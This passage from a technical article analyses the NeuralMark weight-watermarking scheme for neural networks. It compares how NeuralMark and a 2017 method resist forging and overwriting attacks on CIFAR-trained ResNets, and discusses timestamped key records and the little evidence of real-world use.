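Letting a claimant make small choices does little harm, though. Choosing among 100 layers and 10 numbers of filtering rounds gives at most 1,000 tries, which raises the probability of a chance match from 2⁻¹²⁸ to at most about 2⁻¹¹⁸.

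NeuralMark's filter also has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. It selects weights by their position in a list, and reordering the host layer's convolutional filters will generally put different weights in the selected positions. Unlike the 2017 message, NeuralMark's message therefore depends on the order of these filters, and after a reordering an owner would need to restore it as well as the order of the input channels.

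### Overwriting NeuralMark

After four rounds, each party keeps about one weight in sixteen. If the selections are independent, only about 6% of the owner's weights are also in the attacker's selection (calculated here). Embedding the attacker's message more strongly should then do little damage to the owner's, since most of the changes are to other weights.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* tested adding a second watermark to ResNet-18 by retraining a marked CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs while embedding the attacker's mark. The attacker's message matched 100% in every run. "Detected" is the share of the owner's bits still read correctly.

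| Attacker's λ | Learning rate | 2017 method: detected | Accuracy | NeuralMark: detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 100% | 93.30% | 100% | 93.65% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 100% | 93.58% | 100% | 93.44% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 100% | 93.50% | 100% | 93.46% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 94.53% | 92.95% | 100% | 93.53% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 53.90% | 92.89% | 100% | 93.09% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 73.04% | 92.17% | 99.60% | 91.76% |
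| 1 | 0.01 | 62.10% | 91.79% | 92.18% | 91.58% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 47.26% | 79.68% | 50.78% | 75.20% |
| 1 | 1 | 53.51% | 10.00% | 44.53% | 10.00% |

At λ = 1,000, the attack erased the 2017 mark almost completely and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while NeuralMark lost no bits. Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 gave similar results, with detection rates at λ = 1,000 of 57.42% for the 2017 method and 100% for NeuralMark.

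The paper also tested a 2021 scheme that writes its message into the most important weights without a secret key. That scheme resisted forging, but its message fell to 48.82% even at λ = 1, so resistance to one attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

A λ of 10 at a learning rate of 0.001 pushes the attacker's message as hard per step as a λ of 1 at a rate of 0.01. Yet the 2017 mark kept all its bits at the lower rate and fell to 62.10% at the higher one, so most of the damage at higher rates seems to come from retraining on the new task rather than from the attacker's mark.

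Weight decay probably contributes. If the learning rate stays at 0.01 for 100 passes, decay alone shrinks the original weights' contribution to about 2% of its initial size (calculated here), and small changes made for the new task can then flip bits. NeuralMark's own results fit this explanation, since fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 reduced its detection rate to 96.87% even without an attacker's mark.

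### How much the attacker can spend

NeuralMark's watermark was lost at a learning rate of 0.1, where only 50.78% of the bits matched. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* counts this as a failed attack because accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 75.20%. At a learning rate of 1, the network's accuracy was at chance level.

That conclusion is uncertain because the paper has no runs at learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1, and NeuralMark's detection rate falls below the threshold somewhere in that interval. At 0.01, the network had lost about two points of accuracy and the owner had 236 matching bits, nine more than the stricter threshold requires. A learning rate of 0.02 or 0.03 might take the mark below the threshold with an accuracy loss that a thief would accept.

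The other reason is that the paper limits the attacker to 100 passes, on the grounds that someone with more computing power could train a new network and wouldn't need to steal one. But the owner's training took only 200 passes, and the paper gives the attacker the original training data. Training normally starts at a high learning rate and finishes at a low one, and accuracy rises sharply when the rate drops. An attacker could use a rate of 0.1 to erase the mark, then continue at lower rates to recover the accuracy. The paper doesn't test this. It might take nearly as much computation as training from scratch, in which case the paper's argument would hold, but it might also take much less.

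More filtering rounds don't clearly improve detection. At a learning rate of 0.01, detection was 92.18% with four rounds, 94.92% with six and 89.84% with eight. Each round leaves fewer weights to average, about one in 256 after eight, so the averages get noisier. The differences are small enough to be chance in single runs.

The separation between the two marks also depends on the attacker, like the owner, using a filter. Someone who only wants to destroy the owner's mark can change all the weights of a layer, including those that carry the mark.

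### What else a claim needs

Even a perfect defence against forging wouldn't settle every dispute, because an attacker can embed a second watermark. In every overwriting run against NeuralMark, the attacker's own message also matched 100%, so the attacker had a claim too. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* argues that if the owner's mark survives, every copy the attacker has contains both marks, while the owner can produce a copy with only one, which must be the earlier copy.

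How far that argument goes depends on what the thief did:

| What the thief did | Marks in the thief's copy | Marks in the owner's copy | Who can show a single mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a mark, and the owner's survived | Both | Owner's | Owner |
| Added a mark, and the owner's was erased | Thief's | Owner's | Both |
| Forged a key without changing the weights | Both | Both | Neither |

The argument works only for a scheme that resists both attacks. With the 2017 method, a key forged for the stolen copy also fits the owner's copy, because the weights are the same. The thief could also distil the stolen network into a new one that carries only the thief's mark. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* argues that training a new network makes the theft pointless, but distillation can be much cheaper than the original development because it doesn't need labelled data.

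A dated record closes most of these gaps, even for the 2017 method. Before releasing the network, the owner calculates a hash of the key, the payload and the identity of the host layer, and deposits it with a registry or a time-stamping service. The hash commits the owner to the key without revealing it. A forger can't fit a key to the weights before getting them, so a forged key can only have a later date. If overwriting leaves each side with a copy that contains a single mark, the earlier record can settle who owns the network. This requires either that enough of the owner's mark survives in some copy or that the weights are still close enough to show that one network came from the other.

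The record has to fix everything the claimant could otherwise adjust afterwards, including the rule for restoring a shuffled channel order and, for a vendor with many customers, the list of messages. NeuralMark lets the owner add text, such as a name, to the key before hashing. A thief who obtained the owner's key could not then present it under another name, because the hash would change. The experiments did not use this option.

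A claim also needs an examiner whom both sides trust, because checking a mark requires seeing the suspect's weights and the claimant's key. Publishing the key would let anyone compute which change to the host vector removes the message, so each owner could prove ownership in public only once. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* assumes a fully trusted third party and doesn't say who that could be.

### Documented use

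There is little evidence that anyone relies on weight watermarks in practice. The closest thing to a standard is MPAI's description of the 2017 procedure. The copy of Mistral's model that leaked in 2024 was watermarked, but the company didn't say how.

*Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (2023) mentions "applications in the industry" in its abstract without naming one. Li and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers would have to deal with informed attackers before anyone deployed such protection in the real world. None of the works discussed here names a court that has accepted a weight watermark as evidence, a registry that records watermark keys, or a developer that has used a weight watermark to enforce its rights.

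One wouldn't expect research papers to report such cases, and a company with a secret watermark has good reason not to disclose it. Some of the research comes from organisations with a practical interest. Nagai worked at KDDI Research, which belongs to a Japanese telecoms company, and one of NeuralMark's developers works at a subsidiary of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Neither paper reports that its organisation uses the method.
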